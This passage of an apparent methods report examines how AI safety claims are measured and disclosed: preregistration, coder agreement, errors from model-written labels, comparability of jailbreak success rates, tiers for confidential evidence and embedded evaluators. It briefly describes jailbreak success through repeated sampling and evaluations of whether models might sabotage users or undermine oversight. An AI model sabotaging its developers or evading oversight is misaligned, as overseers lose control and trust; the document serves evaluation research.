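The last objection is that planning takes too long when new models come out every month. Registered reports do cause a delay, because the experiments have to wait for peer review, which took five weeks at the 2026 fuzzing workshop. Ordinary preregistration needs no reviewers, so the only delay is the time it takes to write down a plan that researchers have to think through anyway. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams acknowledge that researchers who preregister report more stress and longer projects but still generally recommend it.

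The studies usually take longer than the planning. Hong and colleagues, for example, finished collecting data in August 2025 and published in February 2026. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose using benchmark scores to predict how much a new model would help somebody cause harm, and running new trials on people only as spot checks or when the prediction is worrying. They still consider preregistration essential for these trials, but want government AI safety institutes to store sensitive plans where only authorized people can read them.

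*Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* warns that companies would keep some of their work private, that a registry could point people to dangerous research, and that reviewing entries would take up experts' time. It concludes that a full registry probably isn't worthwhile, and suggests small grants for writing up negative results. These are good arguments against one large new database, but weaker ones against registering individual studies on existing sites.

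### Should governments demand it?

Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams argue that policymakers should demand preregistration, larger samples and the publication of negative results from AI research. They reason that policymakers can't tell reliable findings from unreliable ones, and that companies can exploit the confusion to shape regulation in their favor. The number of papers in information and computer science grew by 72% between 2019 and 2024, about twice as fast as in economics and faster than in any other field they looked at. AI conferences don't require preregistration, and the conferences and their reviewers would have to agree to a mandate.

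Their main policy example, Reinhart and Rogoff's paper on government debt and growth, supports only part of this. A registered plan might have committed Reinhart and Rogoff to a way of weighting countries before they saw how it affected the result, but it wouldn't have caught the spreadsheet mistake, which took someone else with access to the data to find.

A government can set conditions for research it funds without the conferences' agreement. Vaccaro suggests that funders require preregistration for experiments with AI agents, as they already do for clinical trials. The case is strongest for studies that compare groups and will influence whether a model is released, such as trials of whether AI helps people do dangerous things. A dated detection rule would provide most of the benefit for a count of servers, as would a dated codebook for a scorecard.

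## When is a measurement accurate enough to support a claim?

A measurement is accurate enough when its likely errors are too small to change the claim. Preregistration doesn't guarantee this, because researchers can follow a registered plan and still use a method that mislabels a fifth of their documents. Many researchers therefore set a validation threshold, a level of accuracy or agreement that a method has to reach before they use its results. Thresholds exclude bad methods, but a method that passes can still lead to a wrong conclusion.

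### Setting a threshold in advance

Suppose researchers want to know what share of 5,000 AI companies promise outside safety audits, and plan to have a language model read the companies' policies. Before they start, they could commit to using the model only if its agreement with human coders on 500 random policies reaches 0.8, on a scale where 1 is perfect. If the model fell short, they would revise its instructions once and test it on 500 new policies. If it fell short again, people would code a random sample, and the researchers would publish only that result.

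The test policies have to be held out, meaning that nobody used them to write or adjust the instructions. Otherwise the researchers could keep rewording the instructions until the model got those 500 right, and learn little about the other 4,500. The sample also has to represent the data. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that error rates from a convenient set of examples can be misleading if the model is less accurate on some kinds of content, and recommends drawing the test cases by the same random procedure as the data.

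It is easy to leave out a plan for what to do if the method isn't accurate enough. Without one, a team whose method scores 0.74 can decide after seeing the result that 0.7 is good enough.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two coders each read the same 100 policies, and each marks 10 of them as promising an audit. They agree on 90 policies:

| | Coder B: promise | Coder B: no promise |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: promise | 5 | 5 |
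| Coder A: no promise | 5 | 85 |

An agreement of 90% sounds good, but coders who marked 10 policies each at random would agree on about 82: both would say "promise" 1% of the time (10% × 10%) and "no promise" 81% of the time (90% × 90%). Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the coders used:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

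The low value reflects a real problem, because the coders agree on only five of the 15 policies that at least one of them marked as a promise.

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines alpha as 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Alpha works for any number of coders, and for ordered categories it can count a small disagreement as less serious than a large one. In the example, alpha is 0.45, almost the same as kappa.

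Raw agreement is often high and kappa low when one label is rare. In *Demo*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had three small language models judge whether medical chatbots' answers suggested lab tests or a specialist. Each pair of models agreed on 96% to 98% of the answers, but two of the three pairs had a kappa of zero. The models labeled nearly every answer "no" and didn't agree on the exceptions.

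Scorecards of AI companies often report only raw agreement between scorers, such as 75.6% for the White House commitments and 89.4% for the Foundation Model Transparency Index. If the scorers gave points about as often in the first round as in the final scores, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was roughly 0.5 for the White House study and a little under 0.8 for the index. The final scores are probably more reliable than the first-round scores, because both teams discussed their disagreements.

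### Where the cutoffs come from

The usual cutoffs are 0.6, 0.67 and 0.8. The label "substantial" for values above 0.6 comes from a 1977 paper by Landis and Koch, who called their dividing lines arbitrary. Krippendorff recommends at least 0.8 and accepts values down to 0.667 only for tentative conclusions. Liu and colleagues cite 0.6 as an industry standard but add that many texts require 0.8.

These numbers are conventions, as is the 10% tolerance that auditors use to decide whether a result is reproducible. None was calculated from how much error a conclusion can tolerate, which depends on the conclusion. Labels with an alpha of 0.6 may be good enough to find companies worth a closer look, but not to rank two companies whose scores differ by one point.

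When the sample is small, whether a method passes also depends on luck. In the example with 100 policies, the 95% interval around the kappa of 0.44 runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.8, so the same coders could pass or fail any of the usual cutoffs on another 100 policies. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, part of the manual for its document-coding software, recommends a sample large enough to produce five chance agreements on each label. For a label that coders apply to 10% of documents, the sample would need to be 500 documents.

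### Wrong conclusions from AI-written labels

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested what happens when social scientists use language models instead of people to label data. They use "LLM hacking" to mean reaching a wrong conclusion because of the choice of model, prompt or settings, whether by accident or on purpose.

One study took 37 labeling tasks from 21 published studies, such as deciding whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left or right. It had 18 models label the texts with five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. It then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, for example that Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. It tested each hypothesis with the human labels and again with the models' labels, and counted the conclusion from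 the models' labels as wrong if it differed from the one based on human labels.

GPT-4o, the best model, had an error rate of 31%. When the human labels showed no significant difference, GPT-4o's labels showed one 26% of the time. When the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. The 31% averages the error rates for these two cases, so it isn't quite the share of hypotheses GPT-4o got wrong, although the abstract describes it that way. The smallest models had an error rate of about 50%, hardly better than the 53% for random labels.

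Errors were most common when the human labels gave a p-value near the significance limit of 0.05, where the false positive rate reached nearly 70%. This is because significance is all or nothing, so a small change in the labels can change the conclusion. Suppose 60 of 500 American policies and 82 of 500 European policies promise an audit. The difference is significant (p = 0.046), but if the model misses one European promise, it is no longer significant (p = 0.056).

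Some of these errors are less serious than they sound, because the human labels are also only one sample and a p-value of 0.046 is hardly stronger evidence than 0.056. But Baumann and colleagues also found many errors far from the significance threshold, and their estimates changed little when they allowed for uncertainty in the human results.

A researcher who wants a particular result can usually get it by choosing which model and prompt to label the data with. For 94% of the hypotheses where human labels showed no significant difference, some combination of model and prompt produced one. Restricting the choice to the seven best models lowered this to 70%. Registering the model and prompts in advance would remove most of this freedom.

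High accuracy doesn't prevent wrong conclusions. In one task, labels with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 93% still led to wrong conclusions half the time. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, point out that a model with 95% accuracy can badly bias a study if its errors are related to what the study compares. Suppose 50 of 100 large companies and 50 of 100 small ones promise an audit, and the model labels 95% of the 200 companies correctly. If all ten errors are missed promises by small companies, perhaps because these write less formally, the study will report 50% against 40% when there is no difference.

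Models that judge chatbot answers make different errors, so the choice of judge can determine the result. Liu and colleagues used different models to judge the same answers. With one judge, chatbots were significantly more likely to recommend seeing a doctor when patients gave little detail, but with another the result was the opposite.

Baumann and colleagues recommend collecting as many human labels as possible. Analyses that used 100 human labels and no model labels had a false positive rate of about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when they combined human and model labels without a correction. Statistical corrections also reduced false positives, but they increased the share of real differences missed by up to 60 percentage points. The study tested models from 2024 and 2025, so current models probably make fewer errors, but nothing in the study suggests the problem near p = 0.05 will disappear.

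### Do AI coders match people?

The newest comparison is more favorable to AI. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) took one concept from each of 14 political science studies, such as negative campaigning, and drew 100 texts for each. The three researchers and 13 language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, each labeled all the texts independently. The researchers also recruited 165 crowd workers to label some of the texts.

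On the seven tasks where people agreed most, the three people had an average alpha of 0.61 with each other and 0.47 to 0.64 with the models, except for one old, small model. On the other seven tasks, people had an average alpha of 0.28 with each other and 0.29 to 0.44 with the models. Crowd workers agreed with the researchers less than the models did.

People and models also tended to disagree about the same texts. On the more reliable tasks, the models agreed with one researcher on 89% of the texts where the other two researchers agreed with each other, and on 66% of the texts where they didn't. When Nakamura and colleagues clarified the coding rules for one task, alpha among people rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and most recent models also improved. They conclude that ambiguous texts and rules cause much of the disagreement, so a model that differs from a human coder isn't necessarily wrong.

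That conclusion is convincing, but the title's "equivalence" is with people who weren't trained for the tasks and didn't discuss difficult cases. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a trained team would probably agree more. They also wrote the coding rules with help from GPT-5.5, one of the models they tested, which may have made the rules easier for models to follow. Only three of the 14 tasks reached an alpha of 0.667 among people, so by the usual cutoffs neither the people nor the models were reliable enough on most of them.

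Baumann and colleagues found no correlation between human agreement and the risk of wrong conclusions. This conflicts less with Nakamura and colleagues' results than it seems to, because Baumann and colleagues had removed the texts that human coders disagreed about. Most of their tasks with a known alpha therefore had a perfect one, which left little variation in agreement to study.

### Correcting a share for classifier error

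A method with known error rates can still give a good estimate of a share. Sensitivity is the proportion of true cases that the method flags, and specificity is the proportion of other cases that it correctly leaves alone. The flagged share consists of true cases it caught and other cases it flagged by mistake:

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

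true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a model flags 15% of policies as promising an audit, with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. The true share is (0.15 + 0.9 − 1) ÷ (0.8 + 0.9 − 1), or about 7%. Out of 1,000 policies, about 71 promise an audit, and the model flags 57 of them, along with 93 of the 929 that don't. Most of the 150 flagged policies therefore contain no such promise, and reporting 15% would give about twice the true share.

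In *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in add-ons for AI agents, correcting for the classifier's errors changed the estimated share of vulnerable add-ons only from 26.1% to 26.5%. With the reported sensitivity of 82.5% and specificity of 94.2%, the classifier would miss about 46 vulnerable add-ons in every 1,000 and wrongly flag about 43 safe ones, so the errors nearly cancel out in the total. But roughly one flag in six is wrong, which matters to anyone who uses the classifier to decide whether a particular add-on is safe. The correction mattered more in the Frontier Lag audit, where it raised the estimate by about ten points.

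The correction is only as accurate as the error rates it uses. In the audit example, a specificity of 0.88 would lower the corrected share to about 4%, and 0.92 would raise it to about 10%. If the researchers measured specificity on 100 policies without a promise and the model classified 90 correctly, the 95% interval would run from about 0.83 to 0.94. The true share could then be anywhere from zero to about 12%, even if the researchers knew the other numbers exactly.

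Measurement errors matter more when the event is rare. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study that uses a model to find pregnant crash victims in police reports, notes that when about one case in 1,000 is real, false positives outnumber true cases unless specificity is nearly perfect. At a specificity of 99%, there would be about ten false positives for every real case. Testing the model on 300 negative cases without finding an error isn't enough to rule out that specificity, since a model that wrongly flags 1% of negative cases would pass the test about 5% of the time.

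A count of zero can also mislead. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an AI judge that looks for mistakes in conversations with a customer-facing agent. The judge caught only about a fifth of the kinds of mistake that people found, and on one set of conversations it found none. Without human labels, that result puts no limit on the true rate. The same applies when a company reports that its own AI judge found zero harmful answers but doesn't report how many the judge misses.

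### An audit that missed its own threshold

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) asked whether the wording of claims matches the evidence in interpretability research, which tries to explain what a language model does by examining its inner workings. They set an agreement threshold in advance and reported that they had missed it.

They sorted methods and claims into three levels. At the lowest, a researcher observes that some internal activity correlates with a behavior, such as refusing harmful requests. At the middle level, the researcher changes the activity and the behavior changes. Claims at the highest level are about what would have happened otherwise, for example that this activity is *the* mechanism of refusal and no other activity would produce it. They counted a gap when a claim was at a higher level than the method behind it.

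Language models did most of the labeling. Claude Opus 4.5, with human oversight, produced the main labels for 186 claims from 50 papers, and then seven models, including Opus 4.5, independently labeled the same claims. Joshi and colleagues had decided beforehand that agreement among the seven, measured by alpha, had to exceed 0.6. Alpha was 0.66 for the level of the method but fell short at 0.56 for the level of the claim.

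Of the claims that could be scored, 53.5% had a gap between wording and evidence (95% interval about 44% to 63%). For example, papers that use probing (checking whether a simple classifier can read a concept from the model's internal activity) often state that the model "encodes" the concept. Abstracts were no worse than the rest of the papers, so lack of space doesn't explain the strong wording.

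The failed threshold shows in the results, where the share of claims with a gap ranged from 34% to 66% depending on which of the seven models did the coding. Opus 4.5 found gaps in 42% of claims when it worked from a fixed prompt, compared with 53.5% when it had human oversight. Treating conventional phrases such as "the circuit" as harmless reduces the main estimate to 47%. Joshi and colleagues therefore write "roughly half" in the main text and warn against citing the number as evidence that interpretability findings are unreliable.

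They also classify the key word "encodes" inconsistently. Their coding rules put it at the highest level, but the checklist they offer to other researchers puts "X encodes Y" at the lowest. By the checklist's standard, a probing paper that uses the word isn't overclaiming. More agreement among the coders wouldn't have solved this, because coders can agree perfectly while applying a rule that classifies a word wrongly.

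Seven models trained on much the same text may share mistakes. Joshi and colleagues call the models' agreement a consistency check rather than proof that the labels are right. People judged only about 25 of the claims themselves, so human labels for a larger random sample would strengthen the audit.

### When are attack success rates comparable?

An attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a model to comply. Developers and researchers use these rates to claim that one model is safer than another, or that one jailbreak (a trick for getting past a model's safeguards) is stronger. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that these claims often lack support. A comparison makes sense only if both rates estimate the same kind of quantity, a condition the paper calls conceptual coherence, and measure it accurately.

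In one published comparison, a jailbreak that varies the model's settings succeeded on 89% of requests, and another that adds a string of odd text succeeded on 31%. But the first method produced 392 answers per request and needed only one success, while the second produced one answer per request. Even if each attempt has only a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 attempts will succeed 98% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁹²). Chouldechova and colleagues measured the effect of retries by sending harmful requests 50 times each to Llama 2 without any jailbreak. At least one answer complied for 83% of the requests, close to the 88% that another study had reported for its best jailbreak on the same model.

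Measurement error can also create a difference between equally safe models. Suppose an attack truly succeeds half the time on two models, and an AI judge is 80% accurate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the judge can still report 46% for one and 60% for the other:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Successes the judge recognizes | 76% | 90% |
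| Failures the judge mistakes for successes | 16% | 30% |
| Reported success rate | 46% | 60% |

Overall accuracy doesn't show whether the judge makes different errors on the two models being compared. One team found that its judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive safe answers for harmful ones but rarely made this mistake with other models.

Correcting for classifier error removes this false difference only if researchers measure the judge's error rates separately for each model. Both corrected rates are then 50%, the true value. If researchers apply model A's error rates to both models, model B's corrected rate is 73%, and the false difference is larger than before the correction. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) finds that reusing error rates across models can even reverse a comparison.

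Some test requests also don't measure what they should. One study reported that jailbreaks got GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to break OpenAI's rules on political activities more than 80% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in that category and judged that complying with only one would clearly break the rules, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. Even if a judge agreed perfectly with people on whether the model had complied, and so passed any threshold, the success rate would be a poor measure of how often the models broke OpenAI's rules.

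### Pass marks or full uncertainty?

A pass mark gives researchers a reason to tune their results until they pass. Psychologists usually want a questionnaire to score at least 0.70 on Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well its questions go together and is different from Krippendorff's alpha. Hussey, Alsalti and colleagues (2025) collected published values from three very large datasets and found more at exactly 0.70 than legitimate practices can explain. Some researchers probably dropped questions until they reached the mark, and journals may have rejected studies that missed it. A team that validates an AI coder could likewise reword its prompt until the coder passes, so it has to test the coder on cases it didn't use to develop the prompt.

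Reporting only which threshold a study met can also make results look further apart than they are. The audit by Joshi and colleagues passed on methods with an alpha of 0.66 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.77) and failed on claims with an alpha of 0.56 (0.48 to 0.62). Either result could easily have gone the other way.

One way to handle measurement error is to include it in the final result. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written peer reviews, does this when estimating how often two reviewers make a similar point. It repeats the calculation 10,000 times, each time drawing a new random selection of papers and slightly different values for the sensitivity and specificity of the classifier that identifies similar points. The middle 95% of the results form the interval, which is wider when the researchers checked the classifier on fewer cases.

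Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range when some cases have no clear answer. If 30 of 100 policies clearly promise an audit, 55 clearly don't and 15 are ambiguous, the share that promise one is between 30% (if none of the ambiguous policies count) and 45% (if all of them do). Baumann and colleagues recommend reporting the results from every reasonable model and prompt, so that readers can see whether the conclusion depends on which were used.

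Ranges have weaknesses too. They cover only measured errors, so an interval around the success rate for political requests would have been as misleading as the rate itself. Journalists and policymakers may quote only the midpoint. Researchers also still have to decide whether a method is good enough to use at all, which is easier to do honestly if they set a threshold before seeing the results.

Researchers can use a threshold to decide whether a method is accurate enough, and the interval to decide how to word the claim. With an interval from 44% to 63%, for example, Joshi and colleagues can write that about half of interpretability claims go beyond their evidence, but not that most do.

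## What can be claimed when the evidence cannot be published?

Secret evidence can support a strong claim if someone independent has inspected it and is free to report their assessment. If nobody outside has seen it, readers can only take the authors' word. Companies keep much of the evidence about their AI models secret, so this problem affects many of their most important safety claims.

### Why researchers withhold evidence

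Publishing some evidence could help people do harm. A test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon contains questions, and sometimes correct answers, that a weapon builder would want. A list of unprotected servers would show attackers where to strike until the owners fix them. Chat logs, payment records and survey answers contain private information. Data suppliers' contracts often forbid customers to share the data they buy. Companies also protect trade secrets, such as how much computing power they used to train a model.

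Some reasons for withholding evidence last longer than others. An owner can fix a server in a day, and a training method may be worth little to competitors after a year or two, but instructions for a weapon stay dangerous. Authors who withhold a list of servers could therefore commit to a date for releasing it.

An outsider can check whether a company's reasons for withholding evidence are genuine. Anthropic cut five passages from the public version of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers, and let METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, read them. Anthropic had labeled four of the cuts as intellectual property and one as public safety. METR (2026) found the labels mostly accurate, although one passage labeled as intellectual property contained only commercially sensitive information. It judged that publishing the five passages would have had some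 downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk.

A company's reason for withholding information is sometimes ambiguous. Anthropic described its cuts to a later METR report as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That could be a safety reason, if faster competitors make AI development more dangerous, or a purely commercial one.

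### The Oxford proposal for NeurIPS

Vishwarupe and colleagues, four Oxford computer scientists, want NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, to limit the strength of safety claims according to who can inspect the evidence. They define a frontier AI safety claim as a published statement about the safety or controllability of a highly capable general-purpose model, or about how well its risks to society have been reduced. The statement must also be likely to influence governance, technical standards or purchasing. Plain benchmark scores are exempt unless the authors use them to argue that a model is safe enough.

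A model counts as highly capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The definition also includes the 10²⁶ threshold from California's SB 53, which is redundant because any model above it is also above the first. Smaller models are covered if the authors report testing them for certain dangerous abilities: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, autonomous cyberattacks, self-replication, or strategic deception. This applies whatever the test result, so authors can't avoid the rules by finding no dangerous abilities.

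Researchers who cannot publish their evidence would submit a claim inventory with their paper. For each safety claim, they would state its scope, list the artifacts needed to check it, choose a disclosure tier, and describe any uncertainty that restricted access adds. The scope has to specify which version of the model they tested, whether they tested it offline or in live use, and which parts of the testing pipeline were present. The inventory resembles the list of claims written for artifact evaluation, except that reviewers would see it before they accept the paper.

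| Tier | When it applies | Who can inspect the evidence | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Publication adds no serious risk | Anyone, in enough detail to rerun the test | Ordinary empirical conclusions |
| Controlled | Publication is risky, but confidential review is possible | A confidential panel or approved auditors; the public gets a summary and the reasons for redactions | Strong conclusions with qualifications |
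| Restricted | Even confidential review is impossible | Nobody outside | Context only |

Under this proposal, authors couldn't use restricted evidence to argue that a model is below a danger threshold, that its safeguards are adequate, or that a release is justified. If a paper's main result depended on such evidence, NeurIPS wouldn't accept it as an empirical safety paper. Authors would choose the tier, but reviewers could overrule them, because authors may be tempted to call embarrassing material dangerous.

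Under the same limit, a company couldn't use restricted evidence to support a warning at NeurIPS that its model has crossed a threshold. A looser rule for warnings would make sense, because a false reassurance will often do more harm than a false alarm.

The proposal would start in the first year with the inventory and a short checklist, neither of which requires new institutions. In the second year, a confidential panel would review up to five papers per cycle. In the third, accepted papers would carry labels similar to artifact badges: "Publicly Reproducible", "Confidentially Reviewed" or "Restricted Claim".

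### One red-team summary in three tiers

A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Vishwarupe and colleagues give the example of a company reporting that an external red team found no help with weapons above a threshold. To evaluate this, a reader needs the test protocol, the threshold with the reason for it, and a description of what the test covered. They write that companies almost never publish the protocol or the reason for the threshold. The company could word its result differently in each tier:

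| Tier | What the company shares | Strongest wording it could defend |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Questions, or harmless substitutes for them, plus scoring rules and model version | "The model's help stayed below our threshold in this test, which anyone can rerun." |
| Controlled | The same, but with a panel only | "The model's help stayed below our threshold in this test. A confidential panel found the evidence adequate, with these reservations." |
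| Restricted | The claim and the reason for secrecy | "We commissioned a red-team test. Its results are confidential, and we draw no conclusion from them here." |

In their laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues used harmless substitutes of this kind and could publish their methods and results.

Vishwarupe and colleagues also invent a paper to illustrate the panel's review. Its main claim is that a model stays below a threshold for weapons help on 2,400 confidential prompts. The panel accepts this but adds three reservations: the AI judge disagreed with people on about 8% of 200 sample answers, nobody tested the model as an agent, and nobody checked whether it recognized the test. At 8%, the judge would have mislabeled about 190 of the 2,400 answers. Those errors could matter a lot if the result is close to the threshold, but very little otherwise.

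The invented paper contradicts itself about the judge's error rate. Its scope statement says nobody estimated this rate, but the panel cites an estimate and says the authors acknowledged it. A real panel should catch this kind of inconsistency.

### Do the answers to objections hold?

Vishwarupe and colleagues address the objection that the most important tests are too dangerous to disclose. They argue that the controlled tier doesn't require publication, and that medical ethics boards and classified peer review already handle secrets. This is convincing, since companies already show confidential material to METR. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and only the researchers directly involved learn about unreleased models, which they discuss by codename. However, colleagues who could spot a mistake often can't see the evidence.

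Another objection is that a test result may not hold in real use. The reply is that the scope statement discloses this uncertainty but does not remove it, which is a modest and fair claim.

The proposal is less convincing on whether companies need NeurIPS at all. It argues that companies submit their most significant technical work there because peer review gives it legitimacy. But companies justify releases mainly in system cards and risk reports, which no conference reviews. The proposal's main example, Anthropic's disclosure about Claude Mythos Preview, consists of such documents, so the proposed rules wouldn't have applied to it.

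Strict rules might also drive companies away from the conference. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that a company's failure to meet even the controlled tier is information about its claim, but readers only learn of the failure if the company submits a paper. Regulators and large buyers could solve this by applying the same tiers to the reports companies send them.

The last objection is that companies could capture the panel or that secrets could leak. The proposed safeguards include fixed terms, access logs and recusals, but the proposal is inconsistent about who may serve. The main text allows only unaffiliated academics and staff of national AI safety institutes, while an appendix also allows staff of evaluators such as METR if no single developer provides most of the evaluator's funding. The main text also requires recusal after any collaboration in the past five years. METR's *Frontier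 Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so METR staff would have to recuse themselves from many of the papers they understand best.

The panel would also have little time. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate 40 to 60 hours per paper across five to seven members, or about 6 to 12 hours each. That is enough to read a protocol and notice gaps, but probably not to rerun a difficult evaluation. Readers could easily mistake "Confidentially Reviewed" for independent confirmation.

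### What developers can report safely

Tegan McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM, a standard for reporting dangerous-capability tests in system cards and similar documents, in 2025. They began with chemical and biological tests and consulted 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. It doesn't require developers to publish the dangerous questions. It asks for the information a reader needs to judge how good the test was:

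| Topic | What a developer should report |
|---|---|
| Relevance | Which threat the test bears on, and what score would be cause for concern |
| Test design | How many questions there were, and how people or models scored the answers |
| Eliciting abilities | Which model version was tested, whether its safeguards were on, and how testers tried to get its best performance |
| Results | Scores, with the number of runs and the uncertainty |
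| Comparison | How people did on the same test, or why there is no human comparison |
| Interpretation | How the results led to the developer's conclusion about risk |

Misuse risk is a good reason to withhold a test's questions and answers, but a poor reason to withhold its sample size. Knowing that a test had 300 questions, or that an AI judge agreed with experts on 90% of the answers, doesn't bring anyone closer to a weapon. The exact technique for getting around a model's safeguards might help an attacker, so a developer could name the kind of technique and leave out the details.

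Vishwarupe and colleagues modeled their inventory partly on STREAM, which is much easier to adopt because a developer can follow it without a panel or a confidentiality agreement. A developer can follow STREAM and still run a weak test, though the reporting makes the weakness easier to recognize. Readers also have to trust that the report is accurate, whereas the controlled tier lets somebody check whether the test happened as described.

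### Who controls what outside assessors publish?

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, so each arrangement needs its own terms.

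Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, describes a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators publish because they worried about trade secrets. Two days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, puts the team at six people. Anthropic can't veto the team's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including Accenture and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, get less access and more limited rights to publish. A statement that "independent evaluators" checked Claude therefore means little unless it names them.

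OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November, announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a research group that studies AI behavior) and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of models).

| Arrangement | What the company can do | What assessors can tell readers about the limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Require redactions, but not veto a report | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |
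| Four assessors at OpenAI | Redact confidential information and ask for a delay | In Apollo Research's case, the conditions and limitations of its work |
| METR's exercise with four companies, early 2026 | Get a week's notice, without a right of approval; withdraw quietly | Whether redacted information was important to the conclusions |

The OpenAI agreements are narrower than the word "embedded" suggests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people spending four months studying whether models try to undermine their own alignment or oversight. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the program much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman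 had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the program falls short of the pledge but praises the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI acted voluntarily. If Transluce finds nothing wrong with the alignment tests, that will be evidence only about those tests, not about OpenAI's safety in general.

Publication rights determine how much readers can learn from a report, or from the lack of one. If a company can veto reports, readers can't infer anything from the absence of one. If it can only redact, bad news can still come out, but readers may not be able to check the reasoning. A delay matters most when it lasts past a model's release, because the report then comes too late to influence the release decision. METR's earlier exercise allowed companies to withdraw quietly, so readers can't tell whether the four companies in the report are all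 the ones that started.

### What readers learn from a redacted review

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report, which seems broader than the narrow redaction right it had announced three weeks earlier, though METR may have agreed to the report's terms before that announcement.

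METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it. Without this warning, readers might have assumed that the hidden evidence was decisive.

Outside access can also expose overclaims that readers would never find. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in its public August 2026 risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company put its central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

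The public sentence matches the central estimate but leaves out the uncertainty, which is a form of claim drift within a single report. Anthropic could have written "probably a little less than 2, but possibly more" without revealing any of the secret numbers.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. An accurate summary would be that "METR, which saw confidential evidence, thinks Anthropic's July models may have crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agrees that catastrophic risk was low." Readers can see from this who made the judgement and that they can't fully check it.

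Reviews can also lead to corrections. In May, METR (2026) found that the corresponding section of Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic planned changes, and METR published both its original review and an updated one, with a list of the differences.

Readers can see a redacted passage and ask about it, but they can't see evidence that a company left out of its report entirely. In the updated review, METR (2026) explains that the February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and that METR hadn't reviewed whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate.

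### Partial openness

Studies built on confidential telemetry (data that software sends back to its maker) or scan data raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Researchers can be partly open by publishing the code, registering the analysis in advance, and stating which of the usual commitments they didn't meet and why.

In an invented example, a security firm uses logs from its clients' computers to report that 3% of them run Ollama. Its statement could look like this:

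| Commitment | Met? | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the code | Yes | It comes with a small made-up dataset in the same format, so anyone can run it |
| Register the analysis before seeing the data | Partly | Staff had seen last year's totals, but registered the detection rule and denominator before extracting this year's |
| Publish the data | No | The logs identify clients, whose contracts forbid sharing; the firm publishes totals by country and industry |
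| Let an outsider repeat the analysis | Yes | A university researcher ran the code on the real logs and got 3% |

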